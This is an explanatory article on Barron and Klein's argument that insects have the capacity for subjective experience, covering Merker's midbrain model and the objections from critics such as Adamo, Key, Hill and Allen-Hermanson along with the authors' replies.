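# Critics of Barron and Klein on insect consciousness, and the replies

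## What did Barron and Klein argue about insects?

The Barron–Klein thesis is that insects have the capacity for subjective experience because their brains perform the functions that support it in the vertebrate midbrain. Andrew Barron, a neuroscientist who studies honey bees, and Colin Klein, a philosopher of neuroscience, proposed it in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016), a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Both worked at Macquarie University in Sydney at the time. The midbrain is an evolutionarily old part of the vertebrate brain below the cortex, the large outer layer of the human brain. Barron and Klein use the word loosely, to include the basal ganglia and other structures below the cortex.

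To judge whether insects are conscious, Barron and Klein proposed finding out which brain structures make experience possible in humans, working out what those structures do, and looking for the same functions in insects. They started from the brain because behavior, which people usually rely on to judge whether an animal feels anything, is a poor guide for insects. A dog running to its dinner acts rather like a hungry person, so it seems safe to say that it feels hungry. But an angry bee does not behave much like an angry toddler, as Barron and Klein (2018) remark in *What is it like to be a bee?*, a plain-language version of their case.

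### Subjective experience

An animal has subjective experience if there is something it is like to be that animal. The phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote in 1974 about what it is like to be a bat. Philosophers also call this phenomenal consciousness, and in this debate "sentience" usually means the same thing. A thermostat registers the temperature but presumably feels nothing, whereas a person who steps into a cold lake also feels cold.

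Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, distinguish this basic awareness from more demanding abilities: awareness of oneself as a subject, higher-order thought (thinking about one's own mental states) and the ability to report one's experiences. They think an animal can be aware without reflecting on its awareness. Some philosophers disagree because they think experience requires self-reflection. Klein and Barron reply that most researchers accept the distinction, and that it helps avoid treating human consciousness as the standard for all consciousness. They add that the distinction alone does not show that insects feel, since many people who accept it still doubt that they do.

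### The argument in outline

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In vertebrates, integrated midbrain structures produce a neural simulation of the moving animal in space, and this is enough for the capacity for subjective experience.
2. The insect brain performs analogous functions.
3. So insects, too, have the capacity for subjective experience.

The conclusion follows only if brains that process information in the same way have the same capacity for experience. Klein and Barron openly accept this assumption in *Insect consciousness* (2016), their response to a first set of critics. They write that since human and insect brains do not differ fundamentally in the type of processing, the two cannot differ in whether they have that capacity.

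### Merker's model of the midbrain

The first premise comes from the Swedish neuroscientist Bjorn Merker. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), Merker argued that the basic machinery of consciousness lies in the upper brainstem, and offered an account of what that machinery is for. The argument for that location rests partly on the behaviour of animals and children without a cortex.

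Barron and Klein begin with a problem that every mobile animal faces. The animal needs food, shelter and mates, but it rarely finds them in the same place and can usually do only one thing at a time. Its brain therefore has to rank its current needs (motivation), choose an object to approach or avoid (target selection) and choose a movement (action selection).

A brain could handle each of these tasks separately, but the best solution to one depends on the others. The best target depends on what the animal needs, where its body is, how it is moving and how much energy it has left. A thirsty antelope with two pools in view may do better to head for the farther one if it is already running that way. Merker calls this three-way dependence the "selection triangle". A brain can exploit it only by combining the three kinds of information, which arrive in very different forms: patterns of light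 on the retina, joint angles and blood chemistry.

Merker proposes that the vertebrate brain solves the problem with a simulation, in which a model of the body sits inside a model of the surrounding world. Both models share one system of spatial coordinates. The animal's current needs bias what happens in the simulation, and the simulation's output guides the animal's next movement. The origin of the coordinates is inside the modelled body's head, roughly behind the eyes. Merker identifies that origin with the point of view of a conscious subject, the place from which a person seems to look out at the world.

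Breathing, for example, normally runs without awareness. But when the gases in the blood go far out of bounds, the animal may have to act, perhaps by clearing its airway or climbing out of a pit full of carbon dioxide. A bodily need then affects which target and action the animal chooses, and it enters consciousness as a feeling of suffocation. The example fits the model well, but it cannot show by itself that the midbrain produces the feeling. Most of Merker's account describes how an animal controls its behaviour. Much of the later dispute concerns his separate claim that this form of control is experience.

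### The reafference problem

A moving animal changes its own sensory input. When a person turns their head 30 degrees to the left, the image of a deer standing in a field shifts 30 degrees to the right relative to the head, just as it would if the head had stayed still and the deer had run. The reafference problem is how to tell these two cases apart.

One solution uses an efference copy, which Vallortigara (2021), in *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*, describes as a carbon copy of the movement command that goes to sensory structures. The brain can use the copy to predict how far the image should shift and then compare the prediction with the shift the eyes detect. If the head turns 30 degrees to the left and the deer's image shifts 30 degrees to the right, the shift matches the prediction, so the deer has not moved. If the image shifts only 20 degrees, the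 deer has moved 10 degrees to the left.

Klein and Barron, following Merker, think it is more efficient for an active animal with good spatial senses to make this correction once, in a single model that all the senses feed, than to make it separately for each sense. Different senses carry different information about how the body is moving, so combining them gives a more accurate estimate. An animal whose eyes turn in their sockets also needs a common frame of reference to line up what it sees with what it hears, because a given spot on its retina does not correspond to a fixed direction from the head.

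The result is a modelled world that stays still while the animal moves through it. Merker notes in *The efference cascade, consciousness, and its self* (2013) that when people turn their heads, they experience only the head as moving, even though the whole scene sweeps across their eyes. They are not aware of the corrections that keep the scene still. Merker had already suggested in *The liabilities of mobility* (2005) that consciousness evolved to help mobile animals make decisions, because it presents a stable arena for action and leaves out the calculations behind it.

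### The same functions in the insect brain

Klein and Barron's second premise is that the parts of an insect brain together do the same work as a midbrain, although the two look nothing alike. Much of that work converges on the protocerebrum, a large region that connects the others and prepares movement.

| Function | In vertebrates | In insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the moving body in space | Superior colliculus (the layered roof of the mammalian midbrain) | Central complex |
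| Tracking bodily needs | Hypothalamic nuclei | Small clusters of modulatory neurons |
| Choosing between competing actions | Basal ganglia | Competitive processing in the protocerebrum |
| Adjusting responses through learning | Memory circuits of the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |

The superior colliculus combines spatial information from sight, hearing and touch with signals about the position of the eyes and body. The central complex also receives several kinds of spatial information, including the pattern of polarised light in the sky, the movement of objects, and signals from the limbs. Some of its visual signals are already corrected for the insect's own motion, as the model requires to solve the reafference problem. Insects need the central complex to orient themselves and reach for things. The evidence comes from several species, including locusts, cockroaches, crickets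 and fruit flies, so the comparison is with a composite insect.

A hungry honey bee flying to a patch of clover where it has fed before shows how these parts might work together. Modulatory neurons change how its brain responds to signs of food. Its central complex tracks its heading, so when the bee banks left and a hedge sweeps to the right, its brain does not treat the hedge as a moving object. Near the patch, the bee smells clover, and connections in its mushroom bodies, altered by earlier visits, link the scent with nectar. Other circuits filter what it sees, giving more weight to the flowers than to the grass around them. In the protocerebrum, landing competes with flying on or veering away from a sudden shadow, and the winning option controls the wings. After the bee has fed, its hunger signals weaken, the same scent has less influence, and it flies home. Barron and Klein claim that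 a brain which ties need, memory, perception and movement together in this way gives the bee a perspective on its surroundings.

Merker had not expected the model to apply to insects. In 2007 he described the insect brain as little more than the foremost in a chain of ganglia (clusters of nerve cells), each with considerable control over its own segment of the body. He pointed out that an ant can survive without its brain and will still perform many complex behaviours if touched in the right way. Klein and Barron call this picture outdated and reply that small injuries to the protocerebrum near the central complex can abolish an insect's voluntary behaviour. In *Insects join the consciousness fray* (2016), Merker largely accepted their view. His one reservation was that physiologists still had to find out whether the different kinds of information meet in a shared set of coordinates centred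 on the animal.

Size is the other obvious difference. A honey bee's brain has fewer than a million neurons, a mouse's about 68 million and a human's about 86 billion. Klein and Barron argue that the number of neurons matters only if it affects how the brain is organised. Merker agrees, and compares experience to DNA copying, which works the same way for short strands and very long ones. He cites a calculation that about 164,000 pixels would be enough to show everything a person sees with one eye, in black and white, at full sharpness. This figure makes a small brain less of an obstacle, but it doesn't show whether an insect's brain has the right organisation.

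### Capacity and content

Klein and Barron distinguish the capacity to have any experience at all from the content of experience, which is what an animal experiences at a given moment, such as a colour, an itch or the smell of clover. They argue that in humans, structures below the cortex support the capacity, while the cortex does much to shape the content. Damage to the visual cortex can therefore remove whole categories of visual experience from a person who remains conscious.

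The thesis concerns insects' capacity for experience, not the content of that experience, so it does not imply that a bee's experience is rich or resembles a human's. Nor does the capacity guarantee experience at every moment, since other parts of the brain may affect whether an animal exercises it. The original argument did not address pain. When commentators raised it, Klein and Barron said they thought it obvious that insects feel pain in the most basic sense, a sensation that helps protect an injured body, much as hunger protects against starvation. That claim is about content, so it needs support beyond the argument for capacity.

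### Where they draw the line

Some theories attribute consciousness to almost everything, including plants or even fundamental particles, and therefore to insects. Klein and Barron reject such theories. Their own account excludes all plants, many animals and, as far as they knew in 2016, every existing machine.

Klein and Barron do not count box jellyfish as conscious, even though these animals hunt actively and have eyes with lenses. Their nervous system has no centre, and each sense organ steers the animal by acting on nearby nerves and muscles. The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny worm, is a harder case because it has a centralised nervous system, combines information from several senses, learns and remembers. But according to Klein and Barron it lacks spatial senses, so it cannot work out where it is or where things are in relation to each other. A starving nematode moves about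 more and disperses at random, whereas a hungry ant or bee heads for a place where it found food before, even if there is none there now. Klein and Barron take this as a sign that the insect, unlike the worm, can relate its present need to a place it cannot currently sense.

Barron and Klein also use the criterion to trace subjective experience back to the Cambrian, more than 485 million years ago. Crustaceans and arachnids have structures that share an evolutionary origin with the insect central complex, so some version of it probably existed before these groups split. Lampreys, which are primitive jawless fish, have the main parts of the vertebrate system. Barron and Klein leave open whether insects and vertebrates evolved subjective experience separately.

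### Chronology of the exchange

The PNAS paper came out online in April 2016 and in the journal's issue of 3 May. A popular article about it in The Conversation, *Insects can teach us about the origins of consciousness* (2016), is dated 19 April. Three critical letters followed that summer. The biologist Shelley Adamo objected that Barron and Klein had redefined consciousness without explaining it. Key, Arlinghaus and Browman titled theirs *Insects cannot tell us anything about subjective experience* (2016), and Malte Schilling and Holk Cruse wrote the third. Barron and Klein answered all three in the issue of 5 July, in *Reply to Adamo, Key et al., and Schilling and Cruse* (2016).

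Also in 2016, Klein and Barron restated and extended the argument in a target article for *Animal Sentience*, a journal that publishes commentaries alongside its main papers. Neuroscientists, philosophers and animal behaviour researchers wrote 19 commentaries in the first round, and Klein and Barron responded to them together that year. In November 2025 they published a revised account, *Phenomenal interface theory*.

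## Did Barron and Klein explain consciousness or redefine it?

Shelley Adamo accepts that insects form neural simulations of their surroundings. Her objection is to calling this consciousness. Her letter to PNAS, *Consciousness explained or consciousness redefined?* (2016), makes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Barron and Klein define consciousness as a form of information processing, in which a brain simulates the moving animal in its surroundings.
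2. Some robots that steer themselves process information in this way.
3. By this definition, those robots are conscious.
4. But even researchers in artificial intelligence do not consider them conscious.
5. So either those researchers are wrong about the robots, or Barron and Klein have changed the meaning of the word.

Adamo thinks Barron and Klein have changed the meaning of "consciousness". Without the word, she argues, their findings are hardly controversial. In a commentary for *Animal Sentience*, *Subjective experience in insects* (2016), she calls their definition "unusually liberal" and again points out that it could cover some modern robots. The Conscious Entities blog post *Insect thoughts* (2016) had raised the robot problem in May, before the letters came out. It suggested that a unified model of the animal in its world might be necessary for experience but not sufficient.

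Many robot vacuum cleaners map a flat, track their own position in it and return to the charger when the battery runs low. They combine a need, a place and a movement in one system, yet few people suspect that they feel hungry. If they don't, Barron and Klein have to say what the bee has that these machines lack.

### A robot that plans its steps

Malte Schilling and Holk Cruse, who study insect movement and build robots at Bielefeld University, offered a more elaborate machine in *Avoid the hard problem* (2016). They agree that internal simulation is an important step in the evolution of the mind, but see no evidence that it must produce experience. They would rather study two other things that people call consciousness. Access consciousness is having information available to guide reasoning and action, and reflexive consciousness is awareness of one's own mental states.

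Their machine is reaCog, a network of artificial neurons designed to control a six-legged robot called Hector. Cruse and Schilling (2013) explain how it works in *How and to what end may consciousness contribute to action?* Each leg has its own controller, and neighbouring controllers exchange a few signals, so the robot's gait emerges without a central plan. "Motivation units" turn whole behaviours up or down and can suppress one another, so that walking forwards and walking backwards aren't both active at once. Another part of the network handles navigation and selects either one of several learned food sources or a return home.

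The network also contains a model of the robot's body, which works like a marionette. A signal pulls the model's head in the desired direction, the simulated legs follow, and the network uses their joint angles to move the real legs. The network can also use the model to test movements. Suppose the right hind leg is far back and the other five are far forward. If the robot lifts the hind leg, it may fall over backwards, and its routines for walking forwards can't solve the problem. The network then randomly picks a routine from outside the current context, perhaps a backward step with the right middle leg. It disconnects the motors and tries the step on the model, and the robot takes the step only if the simulation succeeds.

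Cruse and Schilling (2016), in *No proof for subjective experience in insects*, concluded that the reaCog network should have subjective experience by Barron and Klein's standard. The network can even do things that nobody has found in insects, such as inventing a new movement. After adding more functions to it, they saw good reason to credit it with some access consciousness and some reflexive consciousness, but they did not credit it with subjective experience, because nobody yet knows what neural activity produces that.

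Barron and Klein could dispute the comparison, because their account calls for a model of the body inside a model of the world, and reaCog has a detailed model of its body but navigates without an overall map. But a robot vacuum cleaner already has such a map, and nothing obvious stops an engineer from combining one with a body model like reaCog's.

Cruse and Schilling also argue that function and experience can be separated in people. In an experiment dating from 1962, participants learned to press a button when they saw a single square, but not when they saw two squares on either side of that position. The experimenters then showed the single square for about 30 milliseconds and the two squares for longer immediately afterward. Participants reported seeing only the two squares, yet they pressed the button. This is good evidence that a learned response can occur without experience of its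 trigger. It is weaker evidence against Barron and Klein, because the participants were conscious throughout and the signal from the single square may have triggered the press by a route that bypassed the integrated model.

### Natural zombies

The philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson had asked in 2008 whether bees might be "natural zombies", real animals that perceive and act without experiencing anything. The zombies that philosophers usually discuss are imaginary beings physically identical to humans but without experience. Natural zombies can differ physically from humans, so someone who thinks that experience is entirely physical can still suspect that bees are among them, because bees may lack the physical process that experience requires. Several commentators on the 2016 papers had a similar worry, that the functions in Barron and Klein's account do not seem to be enough for experience.

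### The reply to the charge of redefinition

Klein and Barron replied in PNAS that Adamo had misread them. They use "subjective experience" in Nagel's sense, and present the processing as what supports experience, not as its definition. A doctor who says that a virus causes measles has likewise not redefined measles. Klein and Barron added that the focus on access consciousness was too restrictive. They acknowledged the hard problem of why any physical process is accompanied by experience, but thought it hard only because nobody yet knows what a satisfying answer would look like.

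Barron and Klein's writing from before the letters supports them on the definition. In an article on the World Economic Forum's site, *Can insects teach us about the origins of consciousness?* (2016), they wrote that everyone agrees bees perform impressive computations. They wanted to know "something more", whether insects sense their surroundings from a first-person perspective. A Macquarie University announcement, *Insects could shed light on evolution of consciousness* (2016), also distinguished processing information from having that processing feel like something to the organism.

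Barron and Klein's critics had some reason to be confused, however. The philosopher Christopher Hill (2016), in the commentary *Insects: Still looking like zombies*, could not find a clear statement of what they meant by subjective experience. In the abstract of the PNAS paper, Barron and Klein wrote that the animal's integrated, egocentric representation of the world "is sufficient for subjective experience". This claim, though not a definition, is stronger than the one they later defended, which concerned only the capacity for experience.

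Adamo's argument about robots also depends only on the claim that such a representation is sufficient for experience. If it is sufficient, any robot with such a representation has experience, whatever the definition. If it is sufficient only for the capacity for experience, the robot still has that capacity. The reply therefore answers the charge of redefinition but not the argument about robots.

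Klein and Barron came closer to an answer in their response to the *Animal Sentience* commentaries. They insisted that the relevant functions be tied to specific biological problems and to the way evolution solved them, beginning with animals that move around under their own control. A robot has no such history, but that alone can't rule out its being conscious, because Klein and Barron also hold that two brains with the same type of processing cannot differ in their capacity for experience. To rule it out, they need to show that the robot processes information differently from a conscious animal.

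### Type-C materialism

In the same response, Klein and Barron describe themselves as "committed Type-C materialists". The term comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, whose *Consciousness and Its Place in Nature* (2003) sorts theories of consciousness by type. Materialists hold that consciousness is physical. Their opponents often use a conceivability argument, which says that if one can coherently imagine a physical copy of a person without experience, then the physical facts do not guarantee experience, and materialism is false.

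Chalmers distinguishes three materialist answers:

- **Type A:** Such a copy is not really conceivable. Once science has explained everything that a conscious brain does, nothing remains to explain.
- **Type B:** The copy is conceivable but impossible, just as water cannot be anything but H₂O even though people can imagine otherwise.
- **Type C:** The copy seems conceivable only because people know too little. There is a deep gap today between physical facts and facts about experience, but a better understanding could close it.

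Klein and Barron expect science to reveal the mistake in conceivability arguments, as they think it has in other fields. Chalmers considers Type C unstable. He argues that physics and neuroscience describe structures and how they change, and that more science will yield more descriptions of that kind. Either such descriptions are enough to explain experience, which is the Type A view, or the gap will remain.

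Even if Klein and Barron are right about this, it does not answer the objections about robots and natural zombies, because neither Adamo nor Allen-Hermanson has to imagine a physical duplicate of anything conscious. A Type-C materialist believes that some physical account will eventually explain experience, but can still doubt that an integrated model of a moving body is that account.

### Does a perspective bring feeling with it?

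The philosopher Mark Rowlands (2016) objects in *Feel or perspective?* that Klein and Barron treat "consciousness" and "subjective experience" as equivalent, which he thinks might undermine their central argument. "Subjective" can mean that an animal represents the world from its own position, with some things near and others far, or that it feels something. Neuroscientists can look for this kind of perspective in an insect's brain, but they need a reason to think that feeling comes with it.

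Klein and Barron answer that they are "cautiously committed" to a tight connection between having a perspective and having experiences. They reject the idea that feeling is a separate property that almost anything could have. Following Nagel, they think an experience is always something *for* the organism that has it, which makes a perspective a plausible requirement for experience. Their thesis about insects also needs the reverse, that a perspective of the right kind is enough for experience. The kind matters because a camera also takes pictures from a particular position, but presumably experiences nothing.

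### A decision with several goals

Klein and Barron gave a fuller answer in *Phenomenal interface theory* (2025), which specifies more exactly what problem a conscious brain solves and adds a restriction on how the brain must solve it.

A foraging bee must choose between nectar and pollen, save enough energy for the flight home and avoid predators. The value of each food depends on her own hunger and on what the colony lacks. Each choice affects later ones because it uses energy and changes where she is, and foraging succeeds only when she returns to the hive.

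Klein and Barron model this as a nonlinear multi-objective Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a series of choices in which the current situation and the chosen action determine the odds of what happens next. "Multi-objective" means that the agent receives a separate reward for each need rather than a single score. "Nonlinear" means that adding up the rewards with fixed weights does not give the right ranking of the options. Brains and computers may be unable to solve such problems exactly in a reasonable time.

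Suppose a bee has two needs, energy for herself and pollen for the colony, and can reach three patches of flowers. Each patch has a value vector, which is a pair of numbers giving the patch's expected value for each need.

| Patch | Energy | Pollen | Total with equal weights | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Value to the worse-served need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar-rich | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3.2 | 0 |
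| Pollen-rich | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Mixed | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

No choice of weights gives the mixed patch the highest total. If energy has weight *w* and pollen has weight 1 − *w*, the nectar-rich patch totals 4*w*, the pollen-rich patch 4(1 − *w*) and the mixed patch 1.8. The mixed patch beats the nectar-rich one only if *w* is below 0.45, and beats the pollen-rich one only if *w* is above 0.55. No value of *w* satisfies both conditions. But a bee that compares patches by how well they meet its worse-served need will choose the mixed patch, which scores 1.8 on that need while the others score 0.

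This is the better choice only if neither need can wait. With time for two trips, the bee could visit each of the other patches once and average 2 for both needs. But an animal often can't put a need off for long. In *Studying the whole of consciousness*, an essay for general readers, Klein and Barron (2025) point out that neglecting any one vital need eventually kills the animal, so its other needs go unmet too.

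The example shows why a brain might keep its needs separate until it chooses. It doesn't yet explain experience, since a spreadsheet could apply the same rule. Klein and Barron place the final choice outside their theory. They consider the step before it, when the brain works out the value vectors, to be the important one.

### The phenomenal interface

The table supplied the bee's values for free. A real bee has to estimate them from moving images, smells, the state of her body and what she has learned about flowers. Klein and Barron call the process that does this the phenomenal interface. They write π for the function it computes:

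π: (sensory input, bodily state, learned values) → (possible actions, each with its value vector)

In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, π usually stands for the rule that chooses an action, but here it stands for the process that evaluates the options.

The interface, like Merker's simulation, corrects for the animal's own movement and brings its senses and needs into a common framework. But Klein and Barron do not require, as Merker does, that this framework be a simple map with the animal on it. An insect that consistently separates its own movement from movement in the world already treats the world as arranged around a point. Klein and Barron call this representing the world "from here", which requires no concept of oneself.

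The interface also makes things attractive or repellent. For example, the scent of clover draws a hungry bee more strongly than one that has just fed. Klein and Barron conclude that the insect has a first-person perspective in which things have subjective value.

This goes further than the 2016 argument towards answering Rowlands, because it means that things can be good or bad for the animal that has the perspective. But "subjective value" is ambiguous in the same way as "subjective experience". The value of a smell is subjective in the sense that it depends on each bee's hunger and history. A cleaning robot's charger also becomes more valuable to it as its battery runs down, and we don't need to suppose that the robot feels this.

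### Solving it in the right way

Klein and Barron count a system as conscious only if it solves the decision problem "in the right way", by computing π, which they say is still unknown. They call this view realizer functionalism. The theory describes a role, but experience depends on the process that fills that role in living animals.

They use this to rule out room-cleaning robots. One can describe such a robot, like an insect, as moving, locating itself and mapping its world. Klein and Barron reply that a shared description is not enough, since the robot is unlikely to do these things the way π does. They also give a new reason for excluding the worm *C. elegans*. Its drives mostly run in parallel and inhibit one another until the strongest wins, so it never has to bring them into a common framework. The same argument might exclude reaCog, whose motivation units also compete by inhibition.

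Deep reinforcement learning is a harder case. These systems use large neural networks to estimate the value of actions, which is close to what the interface does, and Klein and Barron say the resemblance isn't a coincidence. They doubt that present systems qualify because most are feedforward, meaning that signals pass through the network in one direction. Animal brains are full of recurrent loops, which send signals back to earlier stages, and Klein and Barron think these loops make brains much more efficient. But recurrence can't be the whole difference, since reaCog consists largely of recurrent networks. Adamo, by contrast, takes AI to suggest in *Is it pain if it does not hurt?* (2019) that fairly simple circuits that need few resources can produce adaptive behaviour without any experience.

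Klein and Barron leave open whether other machines compute π, now or in the future. They expect the right description of π to concern information processing, so a machine could compute it. In their 2025 essay they doubt that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are conscious, because these have a feedforward structure and no bodily needs to reconcile. But they say anything that integrates the right information in the right way is conscious, whatever it is made of.

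The essay also goes further than the 2016 reply, which described the processing as supporting experience. In the essay, Klein and Barron prefer to identify consciousness with the process of integration itself. They compare it to metabolism, which is an ongoing activity rather than something the body produces. This still doesn't redefine consciousness, just as the discovery that water is H₂O didn't change what people meant by "water". It does commit them to accepting that a robot running the right process would be conscious.

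So the theory partly answers Adamo's question. A machine that merely steers itself no longer qualifies, because it must also estimate the value of its options for several needs in a common framework. Whether a machine that does all this qualifies depends entirely on π, and Adamo can still ask what the bee's way of solving the problem has that the machine's lacks.

The answer depends on how abstractly one describes π. If the description requires vision, it wrongly excludes blind people. If it requires only movement, self-location and mapping, it includes the robot vacuum cleaner. Klein and Barron want a description between these two that covers sighted and blind people, other mammals, and insects, whose circuits are very different. Until someone specifies the function, they cannot show that a description that includes bees also excludes the robot. A sceptic could equally say that bees solve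 the problem, but not in the right way.

Klein and Barron openly assume that activity in certain kinds of structure is sufficient for consciousness. They do not try to prove this, which they think would require solving the hard problem. They compare themselves to the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who assumed that chromosomes had something to do with inheritance and explained why some genes are inherited together, without knowing how chromosomes carry heredity. Morgan could check his account by breeding flies and counting their offspring, but no one can count a bee's experiences in a comparable way. Klein and Barron therefore still rely on evidence from humans that experience depends on structures below the cortex.

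## Is the midbrain enough, and does the insect brain match it?

The brainstem, which includes the midbrain, controls whether the cortex is asleep or awake. In the late 1940s, physiologists found that stimulating certain cells in the brainstem activates the whole cortex, and that damage there can put an animal in a coma. Merker notes that neuroscientists now accept this. But they can still reject Barron and Klein's first premise. As Hill points out, such findings show at most that the midbrain is necessary for experience, while the premise is true only if the midbrain is sufficient. Experience could depend on the brainstem without being produced there.

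Several critics think that human experience depends on the cortex. Key, Arlinghaus and Browman objected on these grounds in their letter to PNAS. Brian Key, a neuroscientist at the University of Queensland, also wrote in a 2016 commentary for *Animal Sentience*, "Phenomenal consciousness in insects?", that no plausible current theory places experience in the midbrain. Merker's theory is an obvious exception, and people and animals with damaged brains provide better evidence than a count of theories.

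### Surgery on conscious patients

Merker begins with the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper, who removed large pieces of cortex from people with severe epilepsy. They used only a local anaesthetic, so their patients stayed awake and talked to them. In 1954 they reviewed 750 such operations. Removing cortex had never interrupted a patient's consciousness, even during the removal itself. Electrical stimulation of the cortex accidentally triggered every kind of seizure except the full pattern of an absence seizure, in which a person stares blankly and loses awareness for a few seconds.

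Klein and Barron conclude from such evidence that the capacity for consciousness does not reliably depend on any one part of the cortex. But Penfield's patients each lost only part of their cortex, and Penfield and Jasper themselves denied that the deeper system works independently of the cortex.

Adults who lose most of the cortex on both sides usually fall into a vegetative state, in which they are awake at times but show no sign of awareness. Merker replies that the damage also disrupts brainstem circuits that normally receive signals from the cortex. Klein and Barron likewise distinguish an animal that has lost its cortex from one that never had it. The distinction is reasonable, since a brain that developed with a cortex may depend on it in ways that an insect's brain does not. But it makes the first premise hard to test in humans, because its defenders can count patients who seem conscious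 with little cortex as support and blame the indirect effects of the damage when other patients seem unconscious.

### Waking from anaesthesia

Barron and Klein cited anaesthesia research as evidence that consciousness returns when structures below the cortex become active again. One of their sources was a 2012 study by Jaakko Långsjö and colleagues, who imaged the brains of people regaining consciousness. Allen-Hermanson (2016), in *Is cortex unnecessary?*, thinks the study supports the opposite view. Långsjö and colleagues linked waking to a network that included structures below the cortex, but also the anterior cingulate cortex (on the inner surface of the frontal lobes) and other frontal and parietal areas. They wrote that minimal cortical activity is necessary.

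Klein and Barron replied that the full sentence reads "only minimal cortical activity is necessary at this point". Långsjö and colleagues went on to say that a conscious state emerges before the cortex has recovered enough for rich experiences. Klein and Barron added that damage to the anterior cingulate on one side tends to disrupt emotional control. Damage on both sides can leave people silent and motionless, but there is good evidence that they remain conscious.

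The study found some cortical activity, though minimal, so it doesn't show that anyone can be conscious without any. It also doesn't show that the cortex is essential, because an area may become active on waking without helping to produce experience.

Another problem is that an unresponsive person may be dreaming. Allen-Hermanson cites a case in which interference with a patient's posterior cingulate cortex cut off awareness of the surroundings. The patient reportedly entered a dream-like state, and so was still having experiences.

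*Foundations of Human Consciousness* (Scheinin, Kantonen and colleagues, 2021) took dreaming into account. According to the review *Awake or Sleeping?*, the researchers gave volunteers propofol or dexmedetomidine, both anaesthetics, until they stopped responding, and also studied people in natural sleep. They woke the volunteers and immediately checked whether they had experienced anything while unresponsive. With the dose held constant, brain scans showed that the thalamus, a relay station below the cortex, was more active during responsive periods, as were two areas of the cortex, the cingulate cortex and the angular gyri. *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia* (Kantonen, Laaksonen and colleagues, 2023) found that activity in the thalamus was lower when people lost contact with the world under three anaesthetics, but not under a fourth, S-ketamine.

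These results aren't evidence for the midbrain in particular. Merker counts most of the thalamus as part of the cortical system, even though it lies below the cortex. The comparison is also between people who are in touch with their surroundings and people who are not, so it doesn't isolate the difference between having experience and having none.

### Removing the superior colliculus or the visual cortex

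Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, argue that if the midbrain produced visual experience, an animal without a superior colliculus would be blind. But removing it has only modest effects on vision in rodents and primates. Damage to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, causes blindness in humans.

Sight also depends on parts of the cortex outside the visual cortex. In one experiment, monkeys went blind when they lost large areas of the frontal, temporal and parietal cortex, although their visual cortex was intact. Their sight began to return within months, but a larger lesion that included the lower frontal cortex caused permanent blindness.

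Klein and Barron can accept these findings, because the lesions affect the content of experience and not the capacity for it. The colliculus is also only one part of the system they have in mind. Researchers infer from its behaviour that a monkey without a colliculus can see, but Key and colleagues refuse to infer experience from behaviour in insects. The human evidence doesn't have this weakness, since people can say they have gone blind.

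Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex can turn towards an object or follow its movement while insisting that they see nothing. This condition, called blindsight, seems to show that the midbrain can guide behaviour without producing experience. Allen-Hermanson has used it to argue that insects might be natural zombies, though he now worries that the comparison rests on crude similarities in behaviour.

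A few patients report a bare awareness that something is there, which Merker took as a sign that the midbrain can support some experience without the visual cortex. Allen-Hermanson answers that surviving patches of primary visual cortex, or other visual areas, could explain these reports. Klein and Barron take no position on whether structures below the cortex can produce any particular visual experience in humans.

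A more recent finding makes blindsight less useful to both sides. The colliculus receives an estimated 10% of the eye's direct connections to the brain, and some researchers think these support blindsight. But in a 2024 conference presentation, *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus depends on visual cortex*, Katz, Yu and Krauzlis reported that the colliculus also needs the visual cortex to respond to visual input. If that holds in humans, damage to the visual cortex impairs the colliculus too, so blindsight doesn't reveal what a fully working midbrain can do.

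### Children born without most of their cortex

Merker's main evidence that the midbrain is enough for consciousness comes from children with hydranencephaly, who lose most of their cerebral hemispheres before birth. In 2003 he joined an internet group for their parents and carers, where he read more than 26,000 messages and saved about 1,200 that described the children's behaviour. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families and filmed the children, who were between 10 months and 5 years old, for four hours.

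Merker found the children awake and often alert. They smiled and laughed, cried when something displeased them, responded differently to familiar people than to strangers, and preferred certain toys and tunes. A familiar adult could lead a child from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Some children kicked trinkets hanging above them to make a noise, or used switches to turn on toys. They also had absence seizures, and their parents could tell when a child was "back". Merker considers this important evidence because an absence seizure is a lapse of consciousness, so a child who has one seems to have been conscious before it.

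Key and colleagues object that Merker did no formal tests and didn't analyse scans of these five children's brains. Children with this condition often keep some cortex, and the more responsive ones might have more working cortex. Allen-Hermanson agrees that some of these children may be conscious, but doubts that informal observation can show that a particular child has no working cortex. Merker called his own account preliminary.

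Merker argues against the idea that leftover cortex explains what the children do. Part of the visual cortex often survives, whereas the auditory cortex rarely does. If the leftover cortex were responsible, the children should respond better to sights than to sounds, but they usually hear well and see poorly. Merker attributes this to their intact auditory brainstem and, in many cases, damaged optic nerves. He also describes a girl, studied in the 1920s, who smiled although her thalamus did not work and a post-mortem found no brain tissue above it.

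This makes it likely that the brainstem produces many of the responses, but the children might still feel nothing. Hill thinks most of the behaviours are too primitive to be good evidence of experience. People with blindsight can also turn towards objects and track them, and a baby's smile may express an unconscious need and prompt adults to care for the baby. He adds that people attribute feelings very readily, even to triangles moving in a film.

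Hill's examples don't cover everything Merker saw. Children also used a switch to turn on a favourite toy, which involves learning what an action will do. This is better evidence of experience than a smile, but it isn't decisive, since nobody has shown that such learning always requires experience. Without brain scans and formal tests of the same children, Merker's conclusion remains possible but not established.

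### Did the cortex take over an older function?

Mallatt and Feinberg, a biologist and a psychiatrist, mostly supported Klein and Barron but thought parts of Merker's account were controversial. They suggested that structures below the cortex once supported consciousness, and that after the cortex evolved, mammals came to depend on it for consciousness. If so, a person might need a cortex to be conscious even though a fish or an insect does not.

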